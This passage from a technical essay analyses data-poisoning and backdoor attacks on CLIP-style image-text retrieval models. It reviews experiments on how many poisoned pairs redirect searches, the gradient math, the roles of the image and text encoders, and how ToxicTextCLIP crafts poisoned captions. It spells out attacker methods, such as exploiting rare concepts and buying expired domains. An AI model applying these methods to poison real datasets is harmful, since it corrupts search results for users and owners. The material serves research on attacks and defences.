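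Yao and colleagues did measure retrieval for triggers. They added either the meaningless word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to captions and paired these captions with photographs of boats. On CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned samples pushed Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80%. Without an attack, a boat appeared in the first ten results for about 6% of queries. Reaching the same level on YFCC took more poisoned samples, 75 for the word and 250 for the sentence. Yao and colleagues think noisy data makes it harder for the model to link the trigger to boats.

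Training from scratch didn't slow the attacks much. On CC3M, the attack on single photographs succeeded half the time by the second pass over the data, and the trigger attacks exceeded 40% Hit@1 within two or three passes.

Concept share would explain why triggers need so few poisoned pairs. Hardly any genuine caption contains "zx", so the poisoned pairs make up nearly all of the model's training examples of it. An attack on ordinary sheep searches has no such advantage. Yao and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't show that 75 poisoned pairs in a million would redirect people who simply type "sheep".

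Less common subjects may be more vulnerable to poisoning. For over half of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, Yao and colleagues couldn't find 30 usable captions in a collection of a million pairs. A few dozen invented captions could therefore outnumber the genuine ones for such a class. Yao and colleagues present the shortage as an obstacle for the attacker, who runs out of captions to copy.

### Does the number stay the same as the dataset grows?

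In their early work on classification, Carlini and Terzis needed three poisoned pairs in 3 million to make a model mislabel one photograph, and 300 to plant a backdoor. They measured the backdoor's strength by the similarity the model computed between any two images carrying the checkerboard patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong until the dataset reached a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million.

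This result fits concept share as well as it fits the idea that only the number of poisoned pairs matters. Ordinary photographs don't contain the patch, so poisoned pairs supply practically 100% of the images with the patch however large the dataset becomes. The weaker attack with 75 pairs shows that a very small number of pairs can still lose some of its effect in a large dataset.

Yao and colleagues instead kept the poisoning rate constant and enlarged the dataset, so the number of poisoned samples grew with it. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. Yang and colleagues saw no such rise on COCO, perhaps because even their smallest version of the dataset already contained enough poisoned pairs (about 355).

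*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested the same question on much larger language models. It reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The number also mattered more than the percentage during fine-tuning. These models write text rather than rank images, and the attacks used triggers, so the result is only an analogy for searches about sheep.

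### From a million pairs to billions

*BadCLIP++*, a recent retrieval experiment, attacked a CLIP model that had already trained on about 400 million pairs. The attackers fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, of which they had poisoned 1,500, or 0.3%. Even after further training on clean COCO data, queries with the trigger returned the attackers' content first 96.6% of the time. So pre-training on a large, mostly clean dataset doesn't protect a model from later poisoning. But the experiment doesn't settle how few poisoned pairs are enough, because the attackers controlled the training and the 1,500 pairs were mixed with about half a million others, not 400 million.

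Public models do get poisoned by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M data that a popular model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP had learned. CC3M has only about 3 million pairs, so this example is also far from the scale of the largest datasets.

The small experiments allow very different predictions for a dataset of 2 billion pairs. If success depends on the poisoned share of the whole dataset, the sheep attack needs 0.08% of 2 billion, or 1.6 million poisoned pairs. If it depends only on the number of poisoned pairs, 125 are enough. If it depends on the poisoned share of pairs about sheep, the answer varies with how many captions are about sheep. If one in 10,000 is, the dataset has 200,000 genuine sheep pairs, and the attacker needs as many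 poisoned ones to match them.

Yao and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker can plant at most 10,000 samples. That is about 5% when there are 200,000 genuine sheep pairs. The Flickr-PASCAL results can't show whether 5% is enough, because nobody has counted the sheep captions in Flickr.

Buying expired domains would get an attacker around this limit only if those domains used to host a lot of sheep pictures. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can cheaply gain control of 0.01% of a web-scale dataset this way, which would be 200,000 pairs in a dataset of 2 billion. But the captions stay the same. If the domains cover a random mix of subjects, only about 20 of the 200,000 captions will be about sheep, and the poison's share of the sheep pairs will also be 0.01%.

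If concept share is the right measure, rare subjects are more vulnerable, and a dataset's size gives them little protection. If a small company or a private person appears in only 500 of 2 billion captions, an attacker could equal the number of genuine pairs by adding 500 poisoned ones, well within the limit of 10,000.

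## Why does poison in one modality change the other?

A poisoned pair like those in the sheep attack combines a genuine photograph of an aeroplane with a genuine caption about a lamb. Only the pairing is false, so training has the same effect whether the attacker thinks of the caption or the photograph as the wrong one. The contrastive loss moves both the photograph's vector and the caption's vector, and a short calculation shows how.

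### The pull on each vector

Take image *j* and caption *k* from a batch of *N* pairs, and call their similarity *s<sub>jk</sub>*. When the image is the query, the caption gets some share among all the captions in the batch. Call it *P<sub>jk</sub>*. When the caption is the query, the image gets a share *Q<sub>jk</sub>* among all the images. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{jk}}=\frac{P_{jk}+Q_{jk}-2\delta_{jk}}{2N\tau}$$

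where *δ<sub>jk</sub>* is 1 if the dataset lists the two together and 0 otherwise. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, give the same result in matrix form.

The similarity is an inner product, so its derivative with respect to the caption's vector is the image's vector, and the other way round. Training moves against the gradient, which flips the sign. The directions in which the loss moves caption *k* and image *j* are therefore

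$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial T_k}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\Big[(2-P_{kk}-Q_{kk})\,I_k-\sum_{j\neq k}(P_{jk}+Q_{jk})\,I_j\Big]$$

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial I_j}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\Big[(2-P_{jj}-Q_{jj})\,T_j-\sum_{k\neq j}(P_{jk}+Q_{jk})\,T_k\Big]$$

The loss pulls each vector towards its listed partner and pushes it away from every other item of the opposite modality in the batch. In a batch of 128 with equal shares, the pull has weight 1.98 and each of the 127 pushes has weight 0.016.

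The caption's formula contains only image vectors, and vice versa. The loss never compares two photographs or two captions directly, so everything the image encoder learns in this training comes through captions. A false caption therefore changes the image encoder, just as a false image changes the text encoder. The aeroplane photo also has the same weight in the lamb caption's formula as the lamb caption has in the photo's formula.

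Nearly all of the push usually comes from the wrong items closest to the query. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that CLIP's temperature was 0.01 at the end of its original training. At that temperature, if one wrong image's similarity to a caption is 0.05 lower than another's, its share of the push on that caption is about 148 times smaller. If the dataset pairs a lamb caption with an aeroplane, the closest "wrong" item is any real sheep photo in the same batch. The false pair therefore moves the caption away from sheep as well as towards aeroplanes, until a batch with the genuine pair pulls it back.

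The formulas are exact for vectors that can move freely. In a real model, the vectors come from encoders whose weights are shared across all inputs, and the two encoders may respond differently to equal pulls. Training either encoder with the other frozen can still produce the redirection, as the next section describes.

### Four vectors on a circle

In this invented example, a sheep caption sits at 0 degrees on a circle, a sheep photo at 20, an aeroplane photo at 90 and an aeroplane caption at 100. At first, every search by cosine similarity returns the right result. The table shows what happens when training brings the sheep caption and the aeroplane photo closer together. The winning similarity is in brackets, followed by the losing one.

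| What moves | First photo for the sheep caption | First caption for the aeroplane photo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sheep (0.940, 0.000) | Aeroplane (0.985, 0.000) |
| Sheep caption to 60° | Aeroplane (0.866, 0.766) | Aeroplane (0.985, 0.866) |
| Sheep caption to 30°, aeroplane photo to 60° | Sheep (0.985, 0.866) | Sheep (0.866, 0.766) |
| Aeroplane photo to 30° | Sheep (0.940, 0.866) | Sheep (0.866, 0.342) |
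| Aeroplane photo to 15° | Aeroplane (0.966, 0.940) | Sheep (0.966, 0.087) |

The false pair ends up with the same similarity, 0.866, in the second, third and fourth rows. But moving only the caption breaks text-to-image retrieval, while the other two movements break image-to-text retrieval. The similarity of a poisoned pair is therefore not enough to predict which searches will fail.

When only one of the two vectors moves, the search that uses it as the query fails first. As the sheep caption turns, it becomes less similar to the sheep photo and more similar to the aeroplane photo, so the aeroplane photo ranks first once the caption passes 55 degrees. The reverse search, with the aeroplane photo as the query, fails only after the sheep caption passes 80 degrees, because the sheep caption has to outrank the aeroplane photo's own caption, which hasn't moved.

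Turning the photo reverses the order of failure. Image-to-text retrieval fails when the photo drops below 50 degrees, and text-to-image retrieval fails only below 20. At 15 degrees both have failed, and the aeroplane caption is closer to the sheep photo (0.174) than to the aeroplane photo (0.087), so people searching for aeroplanes get the sheep photo. An attacker would probably rather avoid this, since it gives the owner a second fault to notice.

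The Flickr-PASCAL results look more like the one-sided case. The class attack by Yang and colleagues brought an aeroplane into the first ten results for nearly all the sheep captions, but only about ten of the 500 photographs failed to retrieve a caption of their own. Even if all ten were aeroplanes, the other 15 aeroplane photographs still retrieved one. This again assumes a ranking against the whole test collection, and sheep captions may have ranked above the correct ones.

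### The gap between images and captions

Matched pairs in a real CLIP model are much further apart than 10 or 20 degrees. A similarity of 0.25 corresponds to about 76 degrees. One reason is that CLIP places images in one region of the shared space and captions in another, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

The circle is still a reasonable picture if the gap is the same for every pair. Suppose each image vector is *a* + *g*/2 and each caption vector is *b* − *g*/2, where *a* and *b* carry the meaning and the gap *g* is at right angles to both. Then

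$$I\cdot T=a\cdot b-\frac{\|g\|^2}{4}$$

Every similarity falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely this holds for CLIP on COCO. The gap was at right angles to the variation among images and captions (mean cosine 0.00, standard deviation 0.06). Averaged over each class of objects, it pointed in almost the same direction for every class, with a cosine of 0.94 to the overall average. For individual pairs the cosine was only 0.70, so a single direction describes the gap well for classes but only roughly for individual pairs. The paper also proves that if the gap is constant and at right angles to the rest, a linear classifier trained on image vectors with a standard squared-error loss works equally well on caption vectors, so the directions that separate sheep from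 aeroplanes in images also separate them in captions.

*AIR* (2025) found a less regular geometry in eight models of this type. It compared the step from one class's average image vector to another's with the corresponding step between their caption vectors. The two steps agreed less when the concepts were further apart. So if training pulls a lamb caption towards the aeroplane photographs, the caption may not end up among the aeroplane captions.

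"Mismatched pairs" are central to Yaras, Chen and colleagues' explanation of where the gap comes from. They call a pair mismatched when another image lies closer to the caption than its own image does, or another caption lies closer to the image than its own caption does. The term does not refer to false captions. At the start of training, when the vectors are random, nearly every pair is mismatched.

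In the model used by Yaras and colleagues, the images and captions lie in parallel planes, and widening the gap has the same effect on the loss as raising the temperature, because it makes the shares more equal. This lowers the loss while most pairs are in the wrong order, so the gap grows. Once the pairs are in the right order, sharper shares lower the loss and the gap shrinks. Yaras and colleagues prove that when training starts from random vectors, the gap is very likely to grow at first, and that it later shrinks no faster than a constant divided by (log *t*)², where *t* is the training time. The learned temperature falls too quickly for the gap to close. They also trained real CLIP models from 100 random starts, and the gap grew in the first ten steps every time.

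A false pair also starts out mismatched in their sense, so the theory suggests that it widens the gap slightly until the model has learned it. But the result that the gap closes slowly assumes that every pair scores higher than its rivals by a fixed margin. That is impossible if the dataset lists the same lamb caption with both a sheep and an aeroplane, because both pairs contain the same caption vector. Ordinary COCO data also breaks the assumption, since each photo has several captions. In any case, a uniform gap cancels out of the ranking, so it can't explain why searches for sheep return aeroplanes.

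### Captions and photographs the model has never seen

The class attack affects new captions and photographs because training changes the encoder's weights rather than storing a separate vector for each item. The encoder uses those weights to process every input.

This is easiest to see with linear encoders, which only multiply their input by a matrix. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk et al., 2023) proves that the loss updates both linear encoders using one shared matrix, which records which image features occur together with which text features. Each training pair adds one term to this shared matrix, so a poisoned pair affects both encoders' updates through the same term.

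Let *x<sub>a</sub>* be the raw features of the poisoned aeroplane photo, and let *T<sub>s</sub>* be the vector of the sheep caption listed with it. After one training step, this term changes the vector of a new photo *x′* by

$$\Delta I(x')=c\,(x_a\cdot x')\,T_s$$

where *c* is a positive number that depends on the step size and on how badly the model currently matches the pair. The new photo moves towards the sheep caption in proportion to its overlap with the poisoned photo. Swapping images and texts gives the same formula for a new caption, which moves towards the aeroplane.

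Suppose the four raw features are wings, sky, metal and cushions, and the poisoned photo shows an aeroplane in flight, (1, 1, 1, 0). A parked aeroplane, (1, 0, 1, 0), has an overlap of 2 with the poisoned photo. A bird standing on the ground, (1, 0, 0, 0), has an overlap of 1, so it moves half as far. A sofa, (0, 0, 0, 1), has no overlap, so it does not move.

This explains how searches for sofas can keep working while the embeddings of unseen aeroplanes move, and it suggests that searches for birds could get slightly worse. Real features overlap more than these, but training on the genuine sofa pairs repairs some of the damage. If a sofa photo drifts away from its caption, training pulls the two together more strongly the next time the pair appears in a batch.

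Deep networks are not linear, but Nakada and colleagues state a similar result for smooth nonlinear encoders. In that result, the relevant overlap is between the two inputs' effects on the weights, which can't be determined by looking at the pictures. The transfer to unseen items has been measured, but the overlap explanation is only a plausible extension of the linear proof. *TRAK* (2023) estimates which training pairs help or hinder a CLIP model in matching an unseen photo with its caption, and its method could be applied to a poisoned model to examine this explanation.

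### Counting pairs in the linear model

Nakada and colleagues also solve a simpler version of the loss exactly, one that uses the similarities directly, without exponentials. If each concept has its own raw feature and the vectors are long enough to hold all the concepts, the solution scores a photo against a caption roughly in proportion to how often the dataset lists their concepts together. With the labelled PASCAL pairs and the 125 poisoned ones, the scores are proportional to these counts:

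| | Sheep photos | Aeroplane photos |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep captions | 125 | 125 |
| Aeroplane captions | 0 | 125 |

The result of a text search for sheep depends on the top row, where the poison competes with the genuine sheep pairs. The result of a search with an aeroplane photo depends on the right-hand column, where the same poison competes with the genuine aeroplane pairs. If the dataset held 1,000 aeroplane pairs, text-to-image searches for sheep would still be tied, but image-to-text searches with aeroplane photos would be safe. The same poison can therefore affect one search direction but not the other because one concept is more common.

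The model leaves out CLIP's rule that every vector has length 1. Under that rule, a photo that training pulls equally often towards sheep captions and aeroplane captions has to point somewhere in between, and a photo pulled mostly towards correct captions will barely turn. So a common target should be harder to bring into sheep searches than the table implies, which may partly explain why redirecting searches to pictures of people worked so badly.

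### Random mistakes and deliberate ones

Web datasets are full of wrong captions, and CLIP learns from them anyway. Nakada and colleagues prove for linear encoders that training can still recover the main features as long as a reasonable portion of the pairs are correct. Newer work gives the cost of the errors. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, let *η* be the fraction of correctly matched pairs among *n*. They prove that the error in the learned features is at most about

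$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}$$

times a constant, once *n* is large enough, and that in some cases it is no better than this. If half of the captions are wrong, the bound doubles, and four times as many pairs bring it back down. With 0.08% wrong captions, the rate in the sheep attack, it rises by only 0.08%.

Those 125 pairs did far more damage because they all contain the same mistake. Pareek and colleagues assume that wrong captions are random and unrelated to the image. Some aeroplanes get captions about sofas and others get captions about trains, so the errors cancel on average and only weaken the correct signal. In the linear model, poisoned captions instead add a fixed link between aeroplane photos and sheep captions, and collecting more data with the same proportion of poison does not weaken that link. A model's tolerance of messy web data is therefore poor evidence that it can tolerate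 an attack.

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) deals with captions that omit or alter part of an image's meaning. For a simplified version of the loss, it proves which parts of the meaning the learned vectors recover and which they leave out. Because these caption errors have a pattern, they are closer to poisoning than random noise is. But the theory describes the supervision as a whole, whereas the sheep attack mixes false pairs for one concept with genuine ones.

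### Does the model learn false pairs slowly or quickly?

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, base their defence, RoCLIP, on how poisoned pairs behave during training. Genuine pairs from one category resemble each other, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up to a large update to the weights. A poisoned pair resembles nothing else in the data, so other gradients do little to reinforce its own. They conclude that the similarity between a poisoned image and its caption grows more slowly early in training, and that poisoned images move away from other images of their category.

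This account rests on reasoning about gradients, not on measurements of them. The supporting evidence comes from a dataset with 15 poisoned pairs that combine a deer photo with captions about trucks. During training, the nearest caption in a random pool was from the right category for most clean images, but the deer photo was not matched with truck captions. However, the model was being trained with RoCLIP, which regularly replaces an image's listed caption with the nearest one in the pool. Without RoCLIP, the deer photo might have moved closer to the truck captions.

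*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It first trains the encoders on images and captions separately, then applies the CLIP loss to every pair once, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. After this, the poisoned pairs had clearly lower similarities than the clean ones. Keeping only high-similarity pairs reduced the share of poison from 0.05% to as little as 0.000375%.

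Bansal and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary training. They added backdoor triggers to 300 images in CC3M and tracked the similarity between each image and its caption during training. With two kinds of trigger, similarity rose much faster for the poisoned pairs than for the clean ones. They saw similar trends with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

Both findings can be right, because *Better Safe than Sorry* compared the pairs after one very gentle training pass, while Bansal and colleagues followed them through normal training. The gradient argument also allows poisoned pairs to be learned quickly if they resemble each other. Backdoored images share a trigger and their captions share a subject, so they form a small, unusually uniform category. When Bansal and colleagues tried to find the poison by flagging the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity, no single stage of training worked for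 every model. Later stages worked well with 75 poisoned pairs but not with 1,000, which suggests that the timing depends on the amount of poison.

The sheep attack is probably one of the poisons that models learn quickly, since all 125 pairs contain the same error and one or two training passes were enough. It also fits badly with the claim that poisoned images drift away from their category, because unseen aeroplane photos moved up the sheep results too. However, the sheep attack fine-tuned an existing model, while RoCLIP's account is about training from scratch. A direct test would measure how closely the gradients of the 125 false pairs agree with one another and with those of the genuine sheep pairs.

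## Which encoder carries more of the poison?

Training on a false pair moves both of its vectors, so the sheep attack could work by moving the vectors of captions, photographs or both. To find out which, Yang and colleagues repeated the class attack with the same poisoned pairs, but trained only the image encoder or only the text encoder and kept the other frozen at its original CLIP weights. The table gives averages over five runs of each version on Flickr-PASCAL, with standard deviations in brackets.

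| Score | Both encoders trained | Image encoder only | Text encoder only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0.208 (0.065) | 0.130 (0.007) | 0.251 (0.041) | 0.000 (0.000) |
| Hit@5 | 0.861 (0.039) | 0.834 (0.024) | 0.754 (0.029) | 0.003 (0.004) |
| Hit@10 | 0.958 (0.017) | 0.955 (0.017) | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.019 (0.009) |
| Hit@20 | 0.998 (0.004) | 0.994 (0.004) | 0.962 (0.007) | 0.043 (0.043) |
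| MinRank | 2.44 (0.44) | 2.82 (0.22) | 3.78 (0.18) | 83.56 (20.18) |

Either encoder can produce most of the effect without the other. The text encoder alone ranked an aeroplane first for a quarter of the sheep captions, almost twice as many as the image encoder alone. However, its average rank for aeroplanes was about one place worse.

### More first places but a worse average

These MinRank figures count first place as 0, which gives them a simple relation to the hit rates:

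$$\text{MinRank}=\sum_{K\ge 1}\left(1-\text{Hit@}K\right)$$

If three photographs rank above the highest-ranked aeroplane, the caption is a miss at K = 1, 2 and 3 and a hit from then on, so it adds 3 to the sum. The result at K = 1 is only one term in that sum. The text encoder alone has fewer misses than the image encoder alone at K = 1 (0.749 against 0.870), but more at K = 5 (0.246 against 0.166) and K = 10 (0.117 against 0.045). About 15 of the 125 sheep captions had no aeroplane in the first ten results with the text encoder alone, compared with about 6 with the image encoder alone.

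Yang and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the geometry suggests a reason for the first-place results. In the earlier example of four vectors on a circle, the caption had to turn 55 degrees to put the aeroplane photo first, while the aeroplane photo had to turn 70. The photo has to turn further because the sheep photo stays as close to the caption as before.

The average may be worse when only the text encoder changes because each new sheep caption has to move, and one with unusual wording may barely move. When only the image encoder changes, a single aeroplane photo that lands among the sheep captions can rank high for all of them. The collection has 25 aeroplane photos and MinRank counts only the best one, so the others can stay where they were. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the attack should work poorly on the same oddly worded captions in every text-only run.

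For this pair of classes, the difference between the two single-encoder versions is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the reported averages and standard deviations, a paired t-test would give a p-value below 0.01 for both Hit@1 and MinRank, regardless of how the five runs are paired.

It is less clear that training the text encoder alone gives a higher Hit@1 than training both encoders. The only comparison that Yang and colleagues report as not significant is Hit@1 for both encoders against the image encoder alone (p = 0.17). But the published averages and standard deviations can't produce a p-value above about 0.10 for that comparison. They can produce 0.17 for both encoders against the text encoder alone, so Yang and colleagues may have named the wrong pair.

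On COCO, where the attack redirects boat captions to dogs, the paper gives one run of each version:

| Encoders that training could change | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | Hit@20 | Hit@50 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 15.3 |
| Image only | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.460 | 0.780 | 0.936 | 17.6 |
| Text only | 0.032 | 0.280 | 0.500 | 0.748 | 0.892 | 23.2 |

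The pattern is the same. The text encoder alone put a dog first for 8 of the 250 boat captions and the image encoder alone for 2, but these counts are too small to mean much. In the first five results the counts were 70 and 49, a more convincing lead for the text encoder. The image encoder overtook it between the tenth and twentieth places, whereas on Flickr-PASCAL it was already ahead by the fifth. Which encoder looks more dangerous therefore depends on how many results people look at.

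### How far the vectors moved

Yang and colleagues also measured which encoder had changed more. They ran the same test inputs through a model fine-tuned on clean data and one fine-tuned on poisoned data, then calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two vectors for each input. They make this comparison several times in the paper and contradict themselves.

| Comparison | Captions | Photographs | Which moved more |
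|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, both datasets | chart only | chart only | Photographs |
| Appendix, Flickr-PASCAL, average of five runs | 0.103 | 0.094 | Captions |
| Appendix, Flickr-PASCAL, one caption per photograph | 0.044 | 0.047 | Photographs |
| Appendix, COCO, one caption per photograph | 0.047 | 0.064 | Photographs |

The appendix concludes from the five-run comparison (p = 0.0071) that text changes more. But after the tests with one caption per photograph, it says that the image encoder is more likely to change. The main text mentions only the second conclusion.

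For the standard Flickr-PASCAL attack, the five-run average is the best evidence because Yang and colleagues repeated the runs to check a small difference. With one caption per photograph, the Flickr-PASCAL gap of 0.003 is about as large as the standard deviations in the five-run test, so it is close to a tie. The COCO gap is wider, but the paper gives no standard deviation for it. None of the Flickr-PASCAL gaps is large. Distances of 0.103 and 0.094 correspond to angles about one degree apart, at roughly 26 and 25 degrees.

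A bigger problem is that the poison probably didn't cause most of this movement. Only 0.08% of the training pairs were false and only one test class in twenty was sheep, yet the embedding of the average test input turned by about 25 degrees. Two clean models trained on different random batches would also produce somewhat different embeddings. The paper doesn't measure that difference, so we can't subtract it from the 25 degrees.

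### Why movement says little about the attack

If training rotates every image vector and every caption vector in the same way, no search result changes. For a rotation *R*,

$$(RI)\cdot(RT)=I\cdot T$$

Large rotations happen in training without poison. *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2023) trained a CLIP model from scratch on COCO and then continued training it on Flickr photographs in five stages. In every stage, the embeddings of more than 90% of the COCO test photographs rotated by over 25 degrees. The angles between these embeddings changed much less, by under 10 degrees in about 80% of cases.

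In that experiment, the share of COCO photographs whose top-ranked caption was correct fell from 14.7% to 6.1%. Ni and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the two encoders turning by different amounts, since most caption embeddings turned by 20 to 30 degrees and most photograph embeddings by more than 30. Search depends on how images and captions move relative to each other, which an average distance for each encoder separately doesn't measure.

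An average can also hide a successful attack. Suppose poisoning moved only the sheep captions, each by a cosine distance of 0.3, or about 46 degrees. Sheep captions are a twentieth of the test captions, so the average distance would be 0.015, about a seventh of the measured 0.103. Measuring sheep captions and aeroplane photographs separately from the other classes would be more informative.

### Which half of the pair did the attacker alter?

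Every version used the same kind of mismatched pair, and the versions differed only in which encoder could learn from it. The paper describes the frozen-encoder runs as "poisoning" only the image encoder or only the text encoder, but this doesn't mean that the attacker tampered with only images or only text.

An attacker can even change what a model learns about a word by editing only pictures. Zhang and colleagues made the word "flower" retrieve Hello Kitty in a model whose queries combine a picture with a sentence. During training, they made small changes to the pictures in the poisoned examples but not the sentences. When they chose the changes to lower the training loss, the share of "flower" queries with Hello Kitty in the first ten results fell from 100% to 5.2% as the changes grew. Changes that raised the loss strengthened the weaker versions of the attack, while random noise had almost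 no effect.

Their explanation is that if the edited picture already brings the query close to Hello Kitty, little loss remains, so the model learns little from the word "flower". With a degraded picture, the model has to rely on the word. This attacker needs access to the fine-tuning process, so the experiment is better evidence of how the two modalities interact than of what an outsider could do.

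Yao and colleagues got higher hit rates by combining an image backdoor with their poisoned captions than by using the image backdoor alone. Using both images and captions can therefore help an attacker get the poison in, but the result doesn't show which encoder carries it afterwards.

### Taking poisoned models apart

Freezing one encoder shows how much of the false link the other can learn on its own. In the standard attack, both encoders change, and each may learn less of the link because the other is learning it too. Replacing one encoder in a trained poisoned model with a clean one could show how much of the link each had learned.

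Xiang and colleagues did this with four other attacks. Three of them put triggers in images, and these succeeded about 99.9% of the time whenever the image encoder was poisoned. With a clean image encoder, the rate was about 9.9%, close to chance for ten classes, even if the text encoder was poisoned. This is expected because the test was image classification and only the image encoder processes the trigger.

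The fourth was Yao and colleagues' caption poisoning, where the poison could not be traced to either encoder by swapping them. But the success rate was only 0.0009 even with both poisoned encoders in place, so there was hardly any effect to trace. The result still shows that poisoning captions does not always make the text encoder misbehave in other uses.

Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower, an attack that changes only the text encoder, to show that a text encoder could carry an attack alone. It gives a sentence with a trigger a vector like that of a target query. In their targeted retrieval test, a target item came first every time. The attack had almost no effect on uses of the model that involve only the image encoder, where its success rate was 0.0017. These results agree with the text-only runs on sheep captions, although BadTextTower needs a trigger.

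Text also dominated in a study of models that generate images. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) put triggers in both text and images and found that the backdoor relied overwhelmingly on the text trigger. The paper suggests that text produced stronger and more consistent gradients. Those models don't rank a collection, so the result is only weak evidence about retrieval.

Nobody seems to have repeated the frozen-encoder experiment on a different architecture, or swapped encoders in a model poisoned with plain mismatched pairs. Zhang and colleagues reran the mismatched-pair attack on composed queries, and the target ranked first for 18.75% of them, but they didn't test the encoders separately. Anyone swapping encoders would also need to test ordinary searches, because encoders from two training runs may be misaligned, as they were for Ni and colleagues.

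Testing more pairs of classes would be as useful as testing more architectures. The existing comparison uses two pairs, sheep to aeroplanes and boats to dogs, and Zhang and colleagues' work on *MP-Nav* suggests that the choice of concepts strongly affects the attack.

### Is one modality more vulnerable?

The frozen-encoder results can't be used to split the poisoning effect into a share for each encoder. On Flickr-PASCAL, training both encoders on the poisoned data improved the best aeroplane's average rank by 81.1 places over the untuned model. Training only the image encoder improved it by 80.7 places and training only the text encoder by 79.8, so the two separate effects add up to nearly 200% of the full effect.

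The answer depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the top result gains more from the text encoder, at least in these two examples. One who wants to appear in the top ten for nearly every sheep search gains more from the image encoder, though on COCO the text encoder was slightly ahead for the top ten. The difference hardly matters to the search engine's owner, because freezing either encoder during fine-tuning would have left most of the attack intact.

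## Do better written captions strengthen the attack?

The sheep attack used unedited captions from the dataset, but a photograph's caption usually mentions more than its main subject. Yao and colleagues give the example "People watch the zebras from the deck of the tent." If an attacker pairs this caption with a photograph of an aeroplane to redirect searches for zebras, the model also learns to link the aeroplane with people, decks and tents, which makes the poison less effective at redirecting those searches.

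Yao and colleagues designed ToxicTextCLIP to reduce this waste. It picks captions whose other details suit the subject, such as grassland for zebras, then generates varied new captions like them. They tested it on CLIP models trained from scratch on a million pairs.

### Choosing the captions

The first step is to separate a caption's background from its subject. A program deletes words from the caption in every possible combination, up to a set limit. The zebra caption has ten words, so a limit of four gives 385 shortened versions. A public CLIP model then scores each version *b*:

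$$\text{score}(b)=\cos(T_b,I)-\cos(T_b,Z)$$

Here *T<sub>b</sub>* is the vector of the shortened caption, and *I* is the vector of the photograph that the caption originally described, not the one the attacker wants to promote. *Z* represents the queried concept and is the average vector of stock phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a drawing of a zebra". The program treats the shortened caption with the highest score as the original caption's background. It still describes the picture but has little to do with zebras.

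With invented similarities, two of the 385 versions might score as follows:

| Shortened caption | Similarity to its photo | Similarity to "zebra" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| people watch from the deck of the tent | 0.22 | 0.55 | −0.33 |
| people watch the zebras from the deck | 0.27 | 0.70 | −0.43 |

The first version ranks higher. Both scores are negative because CLIP usually gives two texts a much higher similarity than a text and an image, but only the order of the scores matters.

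Next, the program ranks the original captions by how similar their backgrounds are to *Z*. The first step picked out the words in each caption that have least to do with zebras, but this step favours captions in which even those words suggest zebras. A caption with grassland in the background therefore ranks above one with a tent.

Yao and colleagues support the idea with two examples. In the first, the whole tent caption scores 72.36 for similarity to *Z*, where 100 is a perfect match, and a ToxicTextCLIP caption about a striped zebra on the grasslands scores 80.23. But the zebra caption begins with "A photo of zebra", which is almost one of the stock phrases used to calculate *Z*, so that wording may explain the higher score. The other example is more convincing. A caption about a girl leaning on an open refrigerator scores 75.30, while one that places the refrigerator in a kitchen between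 dish cabinets scores 87.72. Both captions mention the refrigerator only once.

The paper doesn't include a control that ranks whole captions by their similarity to *Z* without deleting any words, so the benefit could come from choosing typical captions rather than from matching backgrounds. Raising the limit from 4 words to 8 and then 12 made the attacks stronger, which is some indirect evidence for the deletion step. It also made them slower to prepare. The zebra caption has 1,012 shortened versions at a limit of 8.

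### Generating more of them

Many subjects have too few suitable captions. For "bucket" and "hare", more than half of the available captions had backgrounds less than 60% similar to the subject. The second part of ToxicTextCLIP writes new ones. It adds 0.3 times the photograph's vector to the caption's vector, and a small text generator, guided by the photograph, turns the result back into sentences. A filter then repeatedly picks the sentence that shares the fewest words with those already chosen. The new captions join the pool, and the process can start again.

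The results are better written than real web captions by one measure, perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more accurately. Their perplexity was 409, compared with 755 for the originals.

Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. With an ordinary generation method and no filter, 56% of the two-word sequences in the new captions were distinct, and the attack on single photographs succeeded 75% of the time. With a more varied generation method and the filter, these figures rose to 97% and 95.83%. Without the filter, generated captions never beat the selected web captions on their own, for either single photographs or triggers.

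The contrastive loss may explain this. Once the model has learned one of several nearly identical false pairs, the loss produces only small updates from the others.

### Selection and generation compared

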